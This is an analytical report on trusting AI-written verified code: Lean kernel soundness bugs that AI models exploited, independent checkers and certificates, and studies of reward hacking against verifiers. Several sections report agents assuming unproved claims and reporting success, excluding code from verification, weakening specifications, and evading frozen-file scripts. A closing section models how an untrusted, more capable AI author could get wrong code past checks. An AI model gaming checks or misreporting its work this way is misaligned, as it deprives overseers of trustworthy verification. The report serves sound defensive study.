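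nanoda did check them, but it had an unrelated bug. When a proof extracted a field from a value, nanoda did not confirm that the named type was the right one. Kumar's proof put an invalid expression in the place that Lean's kernel skipped, in a form that nanoda accepted. Jeremy Chen had reported the nanoda bug, and it had been fixed, a week before Gopinathan's report, so the proof passed only an older nanoda. Kumar believes the timing was a coincidence but can't rule out that the AI model had seen Chen's report. Joachim Breitner, who reviewed the fix to Lean, suggested that models had become strong enough to find such bugs.

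VulnCheck's *CVE-2026-72844* (2026) lists every version of Lean 4 before 4.32.2 as affected, so the bug was already there when the March search found nothing in the official kernel. It also lists a preview of version 4.33.0, so a higher version number did not guarantee the fix. Brossard (2026), in *Lean 4 kernel soundness bug*, warned on 2 August that no stable release contained the fix, although version 4.32.2, which did, had come out on 28 July.

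Lean's developers listed five soundness fixes in version 4.33.0, including the two above, and one fix for a possible soundness issue. Daniel Selsam of OpenAI then reported another bug, which the company's internal models had found. To save time, Lean's kernel stored which expressions it had found to be equal. If it had found that A equals B and B equals C, it treated A and C as equal. This is correct for equality itself, but the kernel's test for equality sometimes fails to recognise equal expressions. The result of one test could therefore depend on earlier tests, and an OpenAI agent used this to produce two different false proofs.

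OpenAI's models also used a bug in how the kernel decides whether an expression is a proposition to generate a false proof. The first repair missed a second copy of the faulty code elsewhere in the kernel, which had to be fixed separately. Lean released both repairs on 21 August, along with a fix for a counter in its runtime that could overflow on a machine with at least 18 gigabytes of free memory. In principle, someone could have used that overflow to produce a false proof even if the kernel's logic had no errors.

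The table shows how two of the defences dealt with six of these faults. "Lean's kernel again" means exporting the finished proof to a file and checking it in a separate process.

| Fault | Fixed | Lean's kernel again | nanoda |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leftover variables in opaque declarations | 22 July | Not affected | Not reported |
| Unchecked parameters of nested types (Collatz) | 28 July | Accepts the false proof | Older version accepts it, because of another bug |
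| Some propositions not recognised as such | 10 August | Accepts it | Catches it |
| Answers about equality that depend on earlier questions | 21 August | Accepts it | Catches it |
| Invalid expression treated as a non-proposition | 21 August | Not reported | Accepts it |
| Overflowing counter in the runtime | 21 August | Not reported | Not affected |

*Why is it all in the kernel?*, a Machine Logic blog post about the Collatz case, points out that people have found soundness bugs in Isabelle and many other proof assistants, as well as in Lean. More people may have been looking for them in Lean. De Moura expects more such bugs because, in a comment that Brossard quotes, "AIs are really good at exploiting soundness bugs in the kernels."

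### A false proof without a kernel bug

In September the security firm Trail of Bits published a "proof" of Fermat's Last Theorem that would fit on a page. The theorem states that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Anthropic had recently announced a formal proof of the theorem in 13 million lines of Lean. Trail of Bits' proof was nonsense, but Lean's editor marked it as correct.

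Trail of Bits' *A "proof" of Fermat's Last Theorem that fits the margin* traces a contradiction in Lean to a mismatch between two versions of a function, not to a fault in the kernel. Many Lean functions have a logical definition, which the kernel uses, and a compiled version, which runs faster. For one function that extracts part of a text, the two gave different results on certain extreme inputs. The firm derived the contradiction by proving one result with ordinary evaluation and the other with `native_decide`, a feature that lets a proof rely on the result of running compiled code.

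Trail of Bits found the fault while using GPT-5.6 to try out a new code review method. Lean's developers merged a fix for the memory-safety part about three hours after the report and removed the remaining disagreement within five days.

A user could have detected this proof without knowing anything about the fault. Lean can list the axioms behind a theorem, and a proof that uses `native_decide` has an extra one beyond the three standard axioms. But serious projects use compiled evaluation too. *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* mentions proofs about cryptographic code in Microsoft's SymCrypt library that rely on it for part of their checking. A reader can't reject those proofs merely because they have an extra axiom, and has to decide whether to trust Lean's compiler as well.

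### How well the defences work for Lean

Running the same kernel a second time is the weakest defence. Brossard tried it with leanchecker, which replays a compiled proof, and leanchecker accepted a proof that 0 = 1.

Moving the check to a separate process helps against a different problem, tampering. Lean projects can contain *metaprograms*, which construct proofs automatically and run while the project is being built. Metaprograms share a process with the kernel, so a dishonest author may be able to use one to tamper with the check. For proofs from people who may be dishonest, Lean's developers recommend a tool called comparator, which exports the finished proof and has the kernel check it in a process where the author's metaprograms are not running. That was enough to stop the bug Hulin found. It did not stop the Collatz proof, because the exported file still contained the flaw and the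 kernel in the new process had the same gap.

comparator also compares the theorem with a trusted copy of what the author was asked to prove. Rute (2025), in *A better Lean checker*, shows why this matters with a file that makes the plus sign mean multiplication and then proves that 1 + 0 = 0. The proof is valid, since 1 times 0 is 0. The file passes the build, the standard recheck and the list of axioms, and even when Lean prints the theorem, it looks like a statement about addition. Comparing it with a copy in which the plus sign has its usual meaning reveals the trick. Someone still has to write the trusted copy correctly.

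An independent kernel would have been the most useful addition in these cases. The Lean project lists several, including lean4lean and two written in Rust, nanoda and nanobruijn, and argues that disagreements between kernels expose bugs that neither kernel would reveal alone. With up-to-date software, nanoda rejects the Collatz proof and both proofs based on the equality fault. Lean Kernel Arena's *Test "rec-missing-ih"* explains the second result. A kernel derives an induction rule from each data type. The affected versions of Lean's kernel derived the same broken rule again when they replayed the exported proof, while kernels that constructed the rule in their own way found the mistake.

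The number of kernels matters less than how different they are. lean4lean had the Collatz bug because it is a port of Lean's official kernel, and Lean Kernel Arena's *Checker "lean4lean"* warns that it is "not really an independent implementation". But its author set out to verify it in Lean, and *Lean4Lean* (2024) reports that this work uncovered an earlier soundness bug in the official kernel. A port can also avoid a bug that a rewrite has. nanoda accepted OpenAI's false proof about propositions, but Lean's developers believe that lean4lean does not have the bug that allowed it.

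Lean Kernel Arena tests all these kernels on both invalid and valid proofs. It ranks them first by how few invalid proofs they accept, which is the right priority, and only later by speed. Each newly discovered false proof can become another test. Passing the tests shows only that a kernel avoids known mistakes, so a buyer should still run at least two kernels and keep both up to date.

This doesn't mean that proofs finished before the summer are wrong. In ordinary use, another part of Lean checks the parameters that the kernel skipped in the Collatz case, so an honest author was unlikely to run into the bug. The owner of an old proof can recheck it with a repaired kernel and a current version of nanoda. This takes far less work than rewriting the proof, if the source files still exist and build.

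### Making solvers show their work

Solver-based verifiers can reduce the amount of trusted code by having the solver produce a *certificate*, a record of why its answer is right. Suppose x and y can each be true or false, and a solver claims that no combination satisfies all four of these conditions:

1. x or y
2. x or not y
3. not x or y
4. not x or not y

A certificate needs only two more lines:

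> 5. x must be true, from 1 and 2.
> 6. Contradiction, from 5, 3 and 4.

To check line 5, the checker assumes that x is false. Condition 1 then requires y to be true, and condition 2 requires y to be false, so x must be true. For line 6, since x is true, condition 3 makes y true, which violates condition 4. The solver may have searched through millions of combinations, but the checker only follows the references, so it can be small enough to verify.

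Tobias Philipp applied this idea throughout the verification system he describes in *Zero-Trust Formal Methods*. AI agents, mostly running Claude Opus 5.5, wrote all the code and proofs. Philipp decided what they should build and reviewed the specifications, but nobody reviewed the rest. For most types of certificate, the agents wrote two checkers. They verified one in Isabelle and the other, a much faster Rust program, in Verus.

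Verus relies on z3's answers, so the agents also changed z3 to write certificates and used their checkers on every answer Verus had used. They certified all 3,726 answers from 20 Rust packages. Both checkers accepted the certificates for 3,710 of them, and a separate chain of tools handled the other 16, which involved arithmetic on individual bits. The extra checking took 1,345 seconds, about as long as the original verification, which took 1,405. The system also covers *answer-set programming*, a method for finding the best configuration or showing that no attack exists. In that part of the work, both checkers accepted 15,662 proofs from 15,693 runs.

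The perfect score on the Rust packages shows only that the certificates cover the code they were designed for. Three of the packages were the checkers themselves, and Philipp or his agents wrote the other 17 as examples. Philipp makes no claim about other people's programs.

The work also found soundness faults in five solvers and three existing proof checkers, which is evidence that certificates are worth having. One widely used checker accepted a final contradiction with no supporting steps, and another misread numbers that began with a zero. A solver called Sundance ignored commands that limit which conditions are in force, so it wrote a valid proof about a different problem from the one it was given. A checker can catch this kind of error only if it also reads the original problem.

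### What remains trusted

Certificates don't cover Verus's whole translation of a Rust program into questions for a solver. The agents checked the last stage of the translation for each question, but the earlier stages are still trusted. Philipp knows of three soundness bugs in the version of Verus that he used. Each one makes Verus accept a false claim and produce a question whose correct answer is "unsatisfiable". z3's answer is therefore correct, and a certificate checker can't detect the bug. Philipp argues that his own results are safe because a checker that doesn't depend on Verus also accepted every certificate.

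The formal description of that last stage of translation needed six reviews and failed four, although all of the agents' own tests passed each time. In the fourth review, the reviewer built a false proof that the system certified from beginning to end, because two of the system's programs read the same specially constructed symbol differently.

Philipp then planted defects to test the scripts and procedures around the checkers. He had first planned to let the agents attack the system freely, but their safety guardrails blocked or interrupted this, so he used a fixed list of attacks.

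| Attack | Tried | Got through at first |
|---|---|---|
| False proof given to a verified checker | 5 | 0 |
| Change to a specification that should be frozen | 3 | 2 |
| Hidden escape hatch | 4 | 2 |
| Test that tests nothing | 7 | 7 |
| Change to the unverified code that prints the verdict | 3 | 3 |
| Mistake in the translation | 39 | 0 |

All 14 successful attacks exploited the ordinary software around the verified parts, and no attack got through the verified parts themselves. For example, a script blocked agents from editing a frozen specification with their editing tools, but they could change the same file from the command line. One altered checker rejected a false proof internally and then printed "verified". After repairs, none of the listed attacks succeeded, though Philipp knew what those attacks were when he wrote the repairs. The agents also ran under the same user account as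 the scripts that restrained them, so a determined agent could have disabled the scripts.

Freezing a specification prevents changes to it but doesn't fill its gaps. One checker's frozen specification requires that any proof the checker accepts be valid. A checker could meet this requirement and still reject valid proofs when given a secret signal, or copy its input somewhere it shouldn't go. Philipp concludes that only a review of the specification can catch such gaps.

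Mistakes that agents share are even harder to catch. Almost all the agents used the same model, and Philipp acknowledges that separate conversations don't make its errors independent. Using different kernels and solvers limits the effect of shared errors on proofs, but nothing comparable protects the specifications or their reviews. He suggests using a second family of models for one member of each pair. That would help when one model misreads a standard, but published standards can also be wrong. His reviews found a definition in the standard language for solvers that, if taken literally, disagreed with z3 on 12,867 inputs. Comparing two checkers that both followed the definition literally would not have revealed this disagreement.

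## What AI-written verified code has shown so far

AI agents already write verified programs of a useful size. How much to trust these programs depends first on who wrote the specification. If someone else wrote it and the agent can't change it, the agent supplies only the code and the proof. An agent that also writes the specification may prove a property nobody asked for. An agent, or a person using one, may also deliberately try to get bad code through verification.

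### Working to a fixed specification

*AxDafny* (Breen, Letson and colleagues, 2026) tested an AI agent on 250 competition problems, each with a specification in Dafny. The agent wrote a program and a proof, read the verifier's error messages and tried again, up to 20 times. It was not allowed to change the specification or use language features that bypass verification. It solved 56.4 percent of the problems, while GPT-5.5 solved 11.6 percent with a single attempt at each.

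Breen and colleagues then translated the verified programs for the easy and medium problems into Python and ran the competition's own tests on them.

| Difficulty | Verified | Passed the tests | Too slow | Used too much memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 75 of 100 | 32 | 39 | 4 |
| Medium | 52 of 100 | 6 | 44 | 2 |

None of these 127 programs failed because of a wrong answer, which is good evidence for both the proofs and the specifications. (Reviewers had found and fixed problems in 14 of the 250 specifications beforehand.) But 89 of the 127 would have been no use in the competition. The specifications generally set no limit on time or memory, so the agent could pick a slow method that was easier to prove correct. Some of the slowness came from the translation into Python.

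Training can make a model better at writing verified code, but it can also reward cheating. In *reinforcement learning*, a program scores a model's attempts, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. If the score comes from a verifier, a model can raise it by weakening a postcondition until it is trivially true, adding a precondition that excludes difficult inputs, or assuming what it was supposed to prove.

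Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code*, check every submission for these tricks. One check compares the returned specification with the original, clause by clause. A model may change the layout but may not drop, add, weaken or strengthen anything. The other check rejects three families of shortcut:

- assumptions that the solver accepts without proof
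- axioms, admitted proofs and routines whose bodies the verifier skips
- instructions that exclude part of the program from verification

A shortcut that was already in the problem when the model received it is allowed.

The score starts from the weighted share of *proof obligations* that the attempt settles. A proof obligation is a single claim the verifier has to prove, such as that a position lies inside an array. Ma and colleagues fix the list of obligations in advance because a model could otherwise earn credit by setting itself trivial ones. They add 2 for a complete and honest proof, subtract 1 for a changed specification and subtract 3 for a shortcut.

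| Attempt | Score |
|---|---|
| Complete proof, specification unchanged | 2 to 3 |
| Honest partial proof | 0 to 1 |
| Changed specification | −1 to 0 |
| Nothing submitted | −1.5 |
| Proof with a shortcut | −2 or less |

Ma and colleagues wanted a model to score higher for giving no answer than for any dishonest attempt, but their scores rank changing the specification above giving no answer. This doesn't seem to have caused any harm, since the largest model almost stopped changing specifications anyway.

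That model, a 35-billion-parameter Qwen, improved from 66.1 to 93.5 percent on unseen problems from DafnyBench, a collection of small Dafny programs. On SWE-Proof, a set of 500 real issues from Python projects, it improved from 56.3 to 100 percent. Both final figures are slightly inflated because Ma and colleagues chose the best version of the model using the same problems they report results on. The samples were also small, with 124 problems from DafnyBench and 109 from SWE-Proof, so each problem accounts for nearly a percentage point.

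For the 100 percent result, the model only had to write and prove a small program that models the behaviour a fix should have, without involving the project's own code, so the result doesn't show that it fixed every issue. When the model also had to change the project, at most 72.5 percent of its changes passed the hidden tests, while the verifier accepted up to 88.1 percent of the accompanying programs. *SWE-Proof* (2026), which introduced these issues, says its guarantee holds only if its axioms are sound and the verified program matches the code that runs. A panel of AI models audited its specifications, and the paper describes their verdicts as evidence and not proof.

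In another training experiment, the specifications themselves were flawed. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) describes a model that trained against Dafny's verifier and soon settled on short, repetitive answers. Some postconditions required much less than the task did, and others revealed the solution. The verifier correctly accepted programs that relied on these flaws. In a problem about the area of a farm, for example, the specification contained a function that calculated the area, so the model only had to call it.

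### When the agent also writes the specification

An agent that writes its own specification can make the proof trivial by weakening the specification. Huang and colleagues, who train models to write specifications, give a score of zero in the simplest case, where the postcondition is just "true". Such a specification always verifies, so it could otherwise score higher than a serious attempt whose proof fails.

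*Verified but Vacuous* (Vempaty, Sompalle et al., 2026) measures how much the proofs from one existing method cover. A model writes and verifies a program in Dafny, then translates it into Python. Vempaty and colleagues rebuilt this method with Claude Opus 4.7 and ran it ten times on every problem in three collections. The smallest collection, HumanEval, has 164 short problems.

| | HumanEval | LeetCodeDataset | LiveCodeBench v6 |
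|---|---|---|---|
| Samples the verifier accepted | 99.1% | 97.2% | 92.2% |
| Accepted samples with any postcondition | 5.3% | 9.6% | 10.6% |
| Accepted samples with a postcondition that refers to the separate specification | 1.9% | 2.7% | 2.3% |

For the other 94.7 percent of accepted HumanEval samples, the proof covered properties such as whether the program finishes, but nothing general about its answers. Most of the programs were still right, though the proofs had very little to do with that. Of all the HumanEval samples, 92.6 percent passed the basic tests.

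Vempaty and colleagues blame the metric for this, not the method. The method's prompt shows the model an example with no postcondition, followed by some test cases. Dafny assumes those test cases hold during verification and checks them only when the program runs. The model copied the example, as intended. The mistake is to report 99.1 percent as though it measured correctness.

The 1.9 percent figure also needs careful reading, because the check behind it only looks for a name from the separate specification inside a postcondition. A routine that doubles x might have the postcondition "result = 2x", which is a complete specification but fails the check because it doesn't use such a name, so failing doesn't show that a proof is empty. A postcondition that refers to a named condition passes even if that condition is always true. The 5.3 percent figure is more informative, because it is an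 upper limit on the share of samples with any proved postcondition.

Vempaty and colleagues' system rejects any component whose postcondition does not refer to a correctness condition. On two collections of Rust problems, 124 of 1,080 verified samples (11.5 percent) and 229 of 1,545 (14.8 percent) still failed hidden tests. This can happen when the correctness condition is too weak. In their example, a program should return the largest number in a list, but its condition, MaxCorrect, requires only that the result not be negative. Given 5, 3 and 7, the program could return 0 and still be verified. Nobody has worked out how many of the 353 failures have this cause, and some may come from the translation into Rust or from faulty tests.

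The samples that passed the hidden tests had problems too. The second collection had 1,316 such samples, and Vempaty and colleagues also tested the samples' specifications, partly by checking whether the postconditions accept correct outputs and reject incorrect ones. Only 535 samples passed every check, so in most cases the agent had written a working program with a faulty specification.

### A security collection in Ada

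*The Prover Is the Judge* (Philipp, 2026) describes a much larger project. AI agents, using first GPT-5.5 and then Claude Opus 4.8, wrote nearly all of a 78,000-line Ada collection, mostly in SPARK, the subset of Ada designed for proof. The collection includes classical and post-quantum cryptography, TLS 1.3, VPN and SSH software, a certificate authority, and a chat client that runs without an ordinary operating system. Philipp directed the agents and reviewed the results but wrote no code or proofs. The proof tools discharged all 49,280 proof obligations.

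He estimates that supervising the agents took between a twentieth and a fortieth of the time comparable verification by hand would take. He bases this only on FrodoKEM, a post-quantum method for agreeing on a secret key. Supervising its verification took about six hours, while a junior developer had needed about six weeks.

The number of proof obligations is a poor measure of what the proofs establish. The proofs show that the code for the hash functions, AES and one key-exchange algorithm computes the right function, but for every post-quantum algorithm and nearly all of the protocol code, they show only that the program has no run-time errors such as overflows or reads outside an array. Philipp describes four situations in which the verifier was not enough.

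FrodoKEM spreads a message over 64 numbers. Its smallest version carries 128 bits, or two per number, while the larger versions carry 192 or 256 bits and need three or four per number. The agent's code always used two. Every proof still succeeded, because nothing overflowed and no array access went out of bounds. The code also passed the official test vectors for the smallest version, but the vectors for the larger versions exposed the error. Philipp calls this a correct proof of a wrong specification. "Missing specification" might be more accurate, since nothing in the FrodoKEM proofs described the right result.

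**SSH keys.** After two machines have agreed on a secret K, SSH hashes it together with other values to produce the encryption keys. The agent swapped two of these values:

> Standard: hash(K, H, X, session)
> Agent: hash(K, X, H, session)

H is a hash of the earlier exchange, and X is a letter that distinguishes one key from another. Every proof succeeded, and so did the opening handshake, which doesn't use these keys. But when the program connected to OpenSSH, the first encrypted packet failed. Two copies of the agent's program would have communicated without error, because both would have derived the same wrong keys.

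The proofs don't cover timing leaks, so Philipp also made the agent's code pass two timing tools, which test for leaks but don't prove there are none.

The automatic solvers could not settle two claims, one about ML-KEM and one about AES, because of limits in the tools rather than a fault in the code. The agent proved both claims in Isabelle instead.

### How often agents cheat

Philipp's agent also cheated. In its first attempt at ML-KEM, it could not prove some obligations, so it told the verifier to assume them and reported success. After Philipp noticed this in review and banned such assumptions, the agent began excluding pieces of code from verification. He could not ban such exclusions automatically, because code that handles network sockets legitimately needs them.

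*Reducing the Costs of Proof Synthesis on Rust Systems* (2026) gives a typical example in Verus. A routine has to report whether every number in a list is below a threshold. The proof is a single line that assumes the postcondition, and Verus accepts it. *TLA-Verus* (2026) explains that escape hatches like this one exist for stating trusted facts about hardware, libraries and the environment.

The measured rates vary widely. In Ma and colleagues' DafnyBench runs, between 10 and 45 percent of submissions failed the two checks at the start of training, depending on model size. By the end of training, the rate was close to zero for the largest model, and 0.4 percent when that model wrote code for SWE-Proof. *VeruSAGE-Bench* (2025) reports rates below 1.5 percent for every model tested, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, when the prompt included a program that checks for cheating. GPT-5 and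 Claude Sonnet 4.5 are now old, and there doesn't seem to be a comparable figure for the strongest current models.

These rates include only the cheating that checks detected. In *Vero* (2026), agents build whole verified projects in Lean. *Vero* keeps a list of permitted axioms and rejected 368 results that relied on others. This check misses tricks that compile without adding an axiom, so *Vero* also searches for suspicious patterns and refers doubtful cases to a judge.

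Searching for forbidden words is weaker still. *TLA-Verus* lists escape hatches that an author can import under a different name or hide inside a macro, a shorthand that the compiler expands. *A benchmark for vericoding* (2025) includes checks for tricks that its developers discovered only while running their experiments. The check in *VeruSAGE-Bench* was sometimes too strict and rejected correct proofs.

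An agent that proposes changing a specification may be correcting an error rather than cheating. In one *VeruSAGE-Bench* task, a model was working on a lemma stating that a list no longer contains its first element once that element is removed. This is false for the list 1, 2, 1, which still contains a 1 after the first is removed. The model suggested requiring that the list contain no duplicates, which makes the lemma true.

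Ma and colleagues describe a case in which no program could meet the specification. The model recognized this, assumed what it could not prove, and submitted the result. When the check rejected it, the model considered in its written reasoning whether a differently worded assumption would pass. That is a bad sign, but the scoring did not reward reporting that the task was impossible.

### Passing off bad code as verified

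The agents in these studies were trying to finish a task, not to get harmful code past a reviewer. The closest evidence on deliberate deception comes from a person. Kobeissi (2026), in *Verification Facade*, studied hax, the tool that translates Rust into F* for the libcrux library. An F* proof is about the translated model, so it holds for the Rust program only if the two agree. He found three classes of gap:

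- **The translation changes the meaning.** In the model, a calculation that overflows stops the program. In an ordinary release build, the number wraps around and the program carries on.
- **The model leaves an operation undefined.** For example, F* may know that an operation returns a 32-bit number, but not which number.
- **The author adds an assumption.** It has no effect in Rust, but F* treats it as a fact. If it contradicts what the code does, F* can prove anything that follows.

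Kobeissi built five demonstrations, including one for the signature scheme Ed25519 and one for the cipher ChaCha20. Symbolic Software's *The Verification Facade* reports the result of running F* on each with full checking.

| Demonstration | Gap | Passed full verification? |
|---|---|---|
| ML-DSA signing | F* can't establish anything about a loop | No |
| ML-KEM arithmetic | Overflow behaves differently | Yes |
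| Ed25519 key preparation | A false assumption covers a bug | Yes |
| ML-KEM sampling | F* can't establish anything about a loop that may exit early | No |
| ChaCha20 encryption | Bit rotations are undefined in the model | Yes |

Kobeissi attributes the two failures to an unrelated limitation of F*, and points out that projects often admit modules with such loops.

The three successes differ more than the table shows. Only the Ed25519 program contained wrong code. The ChaCha20 program was correct, but F* would also have accepted wrong rotations. The ML-KEM program goes wrong only if another part of the software breaks its precondition. The Ed25519 bug depended on an explicit assumption, which a reviewer can search for. Signing a message and then checking the signature doesn't reveal the bug, but official test vectors should, because they give the exact public key for each secret key.

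Kobeissi's firm also confirmed that, with hax, F* checks for overflow, handles fixed-length loops correctly and rejects a function that violates its postcondition.

Kobeissi told hax's maintainers about the loop problem before publishing. The maintainers don't seem to have answered the paper directly. An earlier post by Cryspen explained that hax gives a loop a default measure of progress that "always fails", and showed how to replace it. That supports a milder reading of the two loop demonstrations, in which a developer will notice the problem when running the full check but not when admitting the module. According to a later post by Cryspen, hax now comes with Aeneas, a tool that translates Rust from a later stage of compilation. Kobeissi had named this approach as the way to close some of the translation gaps.

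### Rules for accepting an AI-written proof

**Someone else writes the specification, and the agent can't edit it.** The receiver should check that the returned specification has neither lost nor gained clauses. One of the checks in *AxDafny* requires every original clause to remain but permits new ones, so on its own it would let an agent add a precondition that excludes the difficult inputs. The agent also needs a way to report that a specification is false or impossible to meet, so that its author can correct it.

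A person should approve every escape hatch. In Lean, the receiver can allow only a short list of axioms, as in *Vero*, and also search for tricks that add no axioms. For other verifiers, the receiver can compare the finished program with the version the agent started from and review every new assumption or exclusion. A few, like those for network sockets, will be justified.

The receiver rebuilds everything by running the verifier from the source files, on a machine the agent can't reach, with no modules admitted. Ma and colleagues calculate each score from the verifier's output and ignore what the model claims about its program. Philipp's experience with ML-KEM shows why, and libcrux shows that honest developers can also end up with unchecked modules.

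**The agent never sees the final tests.** Philipp warns that an agent that writes both the code and its tests can make the same mistake in both. The tests should cover every version of an algorithm, because testing only FrodoKEM's smallest version would have missed the failure in the others. They should also check that the code can communicate with a program written by someone else, because the SSH code would have passed a test against itself. Finally, they should set limits on time and memory and include wrong outputs that the specification must reject.

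These rules are easy to follow for something like FrodoKEM or SSH, where standards bodies have published the right answers or other people have written compatible programs. A company's own payroll or booking system has neither, so the specification and tests will take up much of the time that the agent saves on the proof.

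## How far an author more capable than its reviewers could exploit the gaps

Suppose a company wants a program from an AI system it does not trust. The company writes the specification and accepts the program only if its own proof checker accepts a proof that the program meets it. The AI system is better than the company's reviewers at programming, mathematics and finding faults, and it may try to make the program do something they would reject. This section examines what could still go wrong.

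People were accepting code because it came with a checkable proof, at least in experiments, long before such AI systems existed. Necula's *Proof-Carrying Code* described how a computer can run a program from an untrusted source after checking an attached proof that the program meets a safety policy the computer's owner set beforehand. The check needs no cryptography or outside authority.

### Why the author might not matter

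Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably safe systems*, extend this idea to AI systems of any intelligence. They rely on proofs being hard to find but easy to check. The number of possible proofs grows exponentially with their length, but a checker only has to go through one, step by step. The checker for Metamath, a language for formal proofs, is 300 lines of Python. They would therefore let an AI system write the code and the proof, but not the checker.

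They would also keep humans in control of the specification, with AI helping to ensure that it includes every desirable property. That help is risky if it comes from the system that will write the program, because the system could leave an omission unreported in order to exploit it.

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes a framework with three parts: a safety specification, a verifier and a *world model*, which describes how the AI system's outputs affect the world. The world model lets a specification cover outcomes, such as whether anyone gets hurt, as well as outputs. Dalrymple and colleagues also think that people need to understand only the proof checker, which is a few hundred lines long, and not the program or the proof.

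Tegmark and Omohundro wrote that even the most powerful AI can't fake safety by proving an incorrect theorem. This holds whatever the author's motives, provided the proof checker is correct. In 2026, however, AI models found invalid proofs that Lean's kernel accepted. A 300-line checker would probably be harder to exploit, but seL4's proofs rely on Isabelle and CompCert's on Rocq, both of which have larger kernels.

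The theorem may still be the wrong one, a problem that *Beliefs about formal methods and AI safety* calls the "world-spec gap".

### Can anyone model the world well enough?

*Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (Dickson, 2024) applies an old objection to formal verification, that a proof is about a model and not about the world, to AI safety. For example, engineers used a verification tool to rule out certain faults in the landing software of the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021, but the proof did not cover the landing itself, or even a short circuit in the computer. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and one analysis Dickson cites attributes roughly a fifth of the risk to software. On those figures, perfect software would have reduced the failure rate from 50 to about 40 percent.

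Biology is much harder to model. Tegmark and Omohundro want DNA synthesis machines that operate only with a proof of safety. Dickson replies that predicting what a new virus does to a person would take a simulation of the whole body over several years. In 2022, one of the most advanced simulations covered 20 minutes of simulated time in a single, very simple cell, while a human body has about 36 trillion cells. The simulation would also require measuring the body's starting state, and in 2024 a map of one-millionth of a brain took up 1.4 petabytes.

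Even with a perfect model, the buyer of such a machine would have to confirm that it is the one the proof describes, with no hidden changes to its circuits. Dickson thinks this would require continuous physical inspection.

A reader replied to Dickson that he was attacking a stronger claim than Dalrymple and colleagues make. One of their examples is a synthesiser that provably can't make *certain* pathogens, which requires a list and a way to compare sequences, not a simulated body. The correction is fair, but the narrower guarantee is weaker, since a list can't include a pathogen nobody has thought of, and a more capable designer may think of one.

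Dalrymple and colleagues have three answers to the objection that the world is too complex to model. One is that a model can include its own uncertainty. Suppose it is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, and someone has proved in the model that a controller is safe for n steps. The controller is then safe in the real world with probability at least:

> (1 − ε)^n

For a controller that acts once a second, with ε at one in a million, this gives a guaranteed minimum of 92 percent for a day and practically zero for a year. The controller may do far better than the minimum, but the guarantee is useless over a year.

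An untrusted author could also invalidate an estimate of ε based on past operation, although the formula would still hold. Such an estimate measures how often the model fails under ordinary behaviour. An author who knows which situations the model gets wrong could write a controller that steers the system towards them, and the error rate there may be much higher.

Their second answer is that an AI system that can reliably carry out complicated plans must be able to predict the world, so accurate models must be possible. This is plausible, but the reviewers may not have such a model. If only the untrusted author has one, then only the author knows where the reviewers' model is wrong.

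Their third answer is more convincing. Every approach to AI safety relies on assumptions about the world, and a formal model at least makes them explicit.

Dalrymple and colleagues also acknowledge that a measurable substitute for harm may work well until a system starts to optimise for it, an instance of *Goodhart's law*. They conclude that a specification may have to be highly accurate if the system is good at planning. They also want specifications that can be satisfied completely, so that a system has no reason to keep optimising. That should help with a system whose only aim is to meet the specification, but not with one that has another aim.

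### Software that nobody can specify

Mike Dodds of the research company Galois raises a more basic difficulty in *Specifications Don't Exist* (2025). He thinks that verifying a system is "merely expensive" once a good specification exists, but that for most systems nobody can write a precise and coherent specification with present methods. The exceptions, which include compilers, cryptographic libraries, parsers and microkernels, have clear boundaries, fairly simple mathematical descriptions, and users who agree on what the software should do. Dodds points out that these are also the best-known successes of formal verification.

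Galois spent several years trying to formalise the PDF document format. Although PDF has a maintained standard and many working programs, the resulting specification neither matched existing PDF readers nor settled what a correct reader should do. Many real PDF files break the standard, and every reader tries to repair them in its own way, because users blame the program when a file won't open. Two readers can therefore interpret the same file differently.

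Dodds describes similar trouble with clients. Some offer a two-slide presentation as their specification, and others a 7,000-page document. When he finds that a system contradicts its specification, the client may say that the difference doesn't matter, or that they changed the system six months ago. He suggests that most systems have a core that follows some formal specification, surrounded by behaviour that nobody has decided anything about.

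An untrusted author has a lot of freedom in that surrounding area. If nobody has decided what a program should do with a damaged file, no proof can show that the program does the wrong thing.

Dodds expected AI to make proofs easy to produce. He predicted that people would then verify the compilers and microkernels and get stuck, because "Even Claude can't tell us what to want." Two months later, Dodds (2025) wrote that he was astonished to find Claude Code quite good at proving theorems. The Ada security collection of 2026 fits both parts of his prediction, because AI agents completed its proofs but nothing in those proofs described the right result for FrodoKEM.

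Tegmark gives a more hopeful example in a talk, *Provably Safe AI*. An automated method extracted an algorithm from a trained neural network and rewrote it in Python, and a proof in Dafny showed that the program adds any numbers correctly. Tegmark calls this a toy example, and it does little to answer Dodds because addition is so simple to specify. Tegmark also argues that AGI, AI with broadly human-level abilities, should be illegal without quantitative safety bounds, just as it is illegal to sell drugs without them.

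Another talk, *Formal Verification is Overrated*, supports using AI to write verified software but rejects this as a replacement for AI safety work. One reason it gives is that developers who built only such software, and no generally capable AI, could not compete. Tegmark's proposed law would address that problem only if it applied to all competitors.

### Honest authors rarely use the gaps

Almost all verified software on record was written by people who wanted it to work. When their specifications left something out, they usually wrote the right code anyway, as in Amazon's Encryption SDK and IronFleet.

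A count of failures in use would include neither case, yet anyone could have deliberately exploited either gap and the result would still have passed verification. A low rate of failures in use therefore shows that honest authors rarely introduce errors through these gaps by accident, but the gaps themselves could still be common.

Suppose that a fraction g of wrong programs pass every check. An honest author who makes one mistake gets it past the checks with probability g. An author who wants a wrong program accepted can try N candidates and submit one that passes. If the candidates are like independent random draws, this succeeds with probability:

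> 1 − (1 − g)^N

If g is one in a million, a single honest mistake is very unlikely to pass. An author who tries a million candidates has a 63 percent chance of getting at least one through, and an author who tries ten million will almost always succeed.

The company might add a second check that also misses one wrong program in a million. If the two checks have independent gaps, their miss rates multiply, and only one wrong program in a trillion passes both. Dalrymple and colleagues apply the same rule to redundant components in a car, which must also fail independently for the rule to hold. The next table shows the author's chance of success when the second check accepts different shares of the wrong programs that pass the first.

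| Share that also passes the second check | 1 candidate | 1 million candidates | 10 million candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
| All (the gaps are the same) | 1 in a million | 63% | 99.995% |
| Half | 1 in 2 million | 39% | 99.3% |
| 1 percent | 1 in 100 million | 1% | 9.5% |
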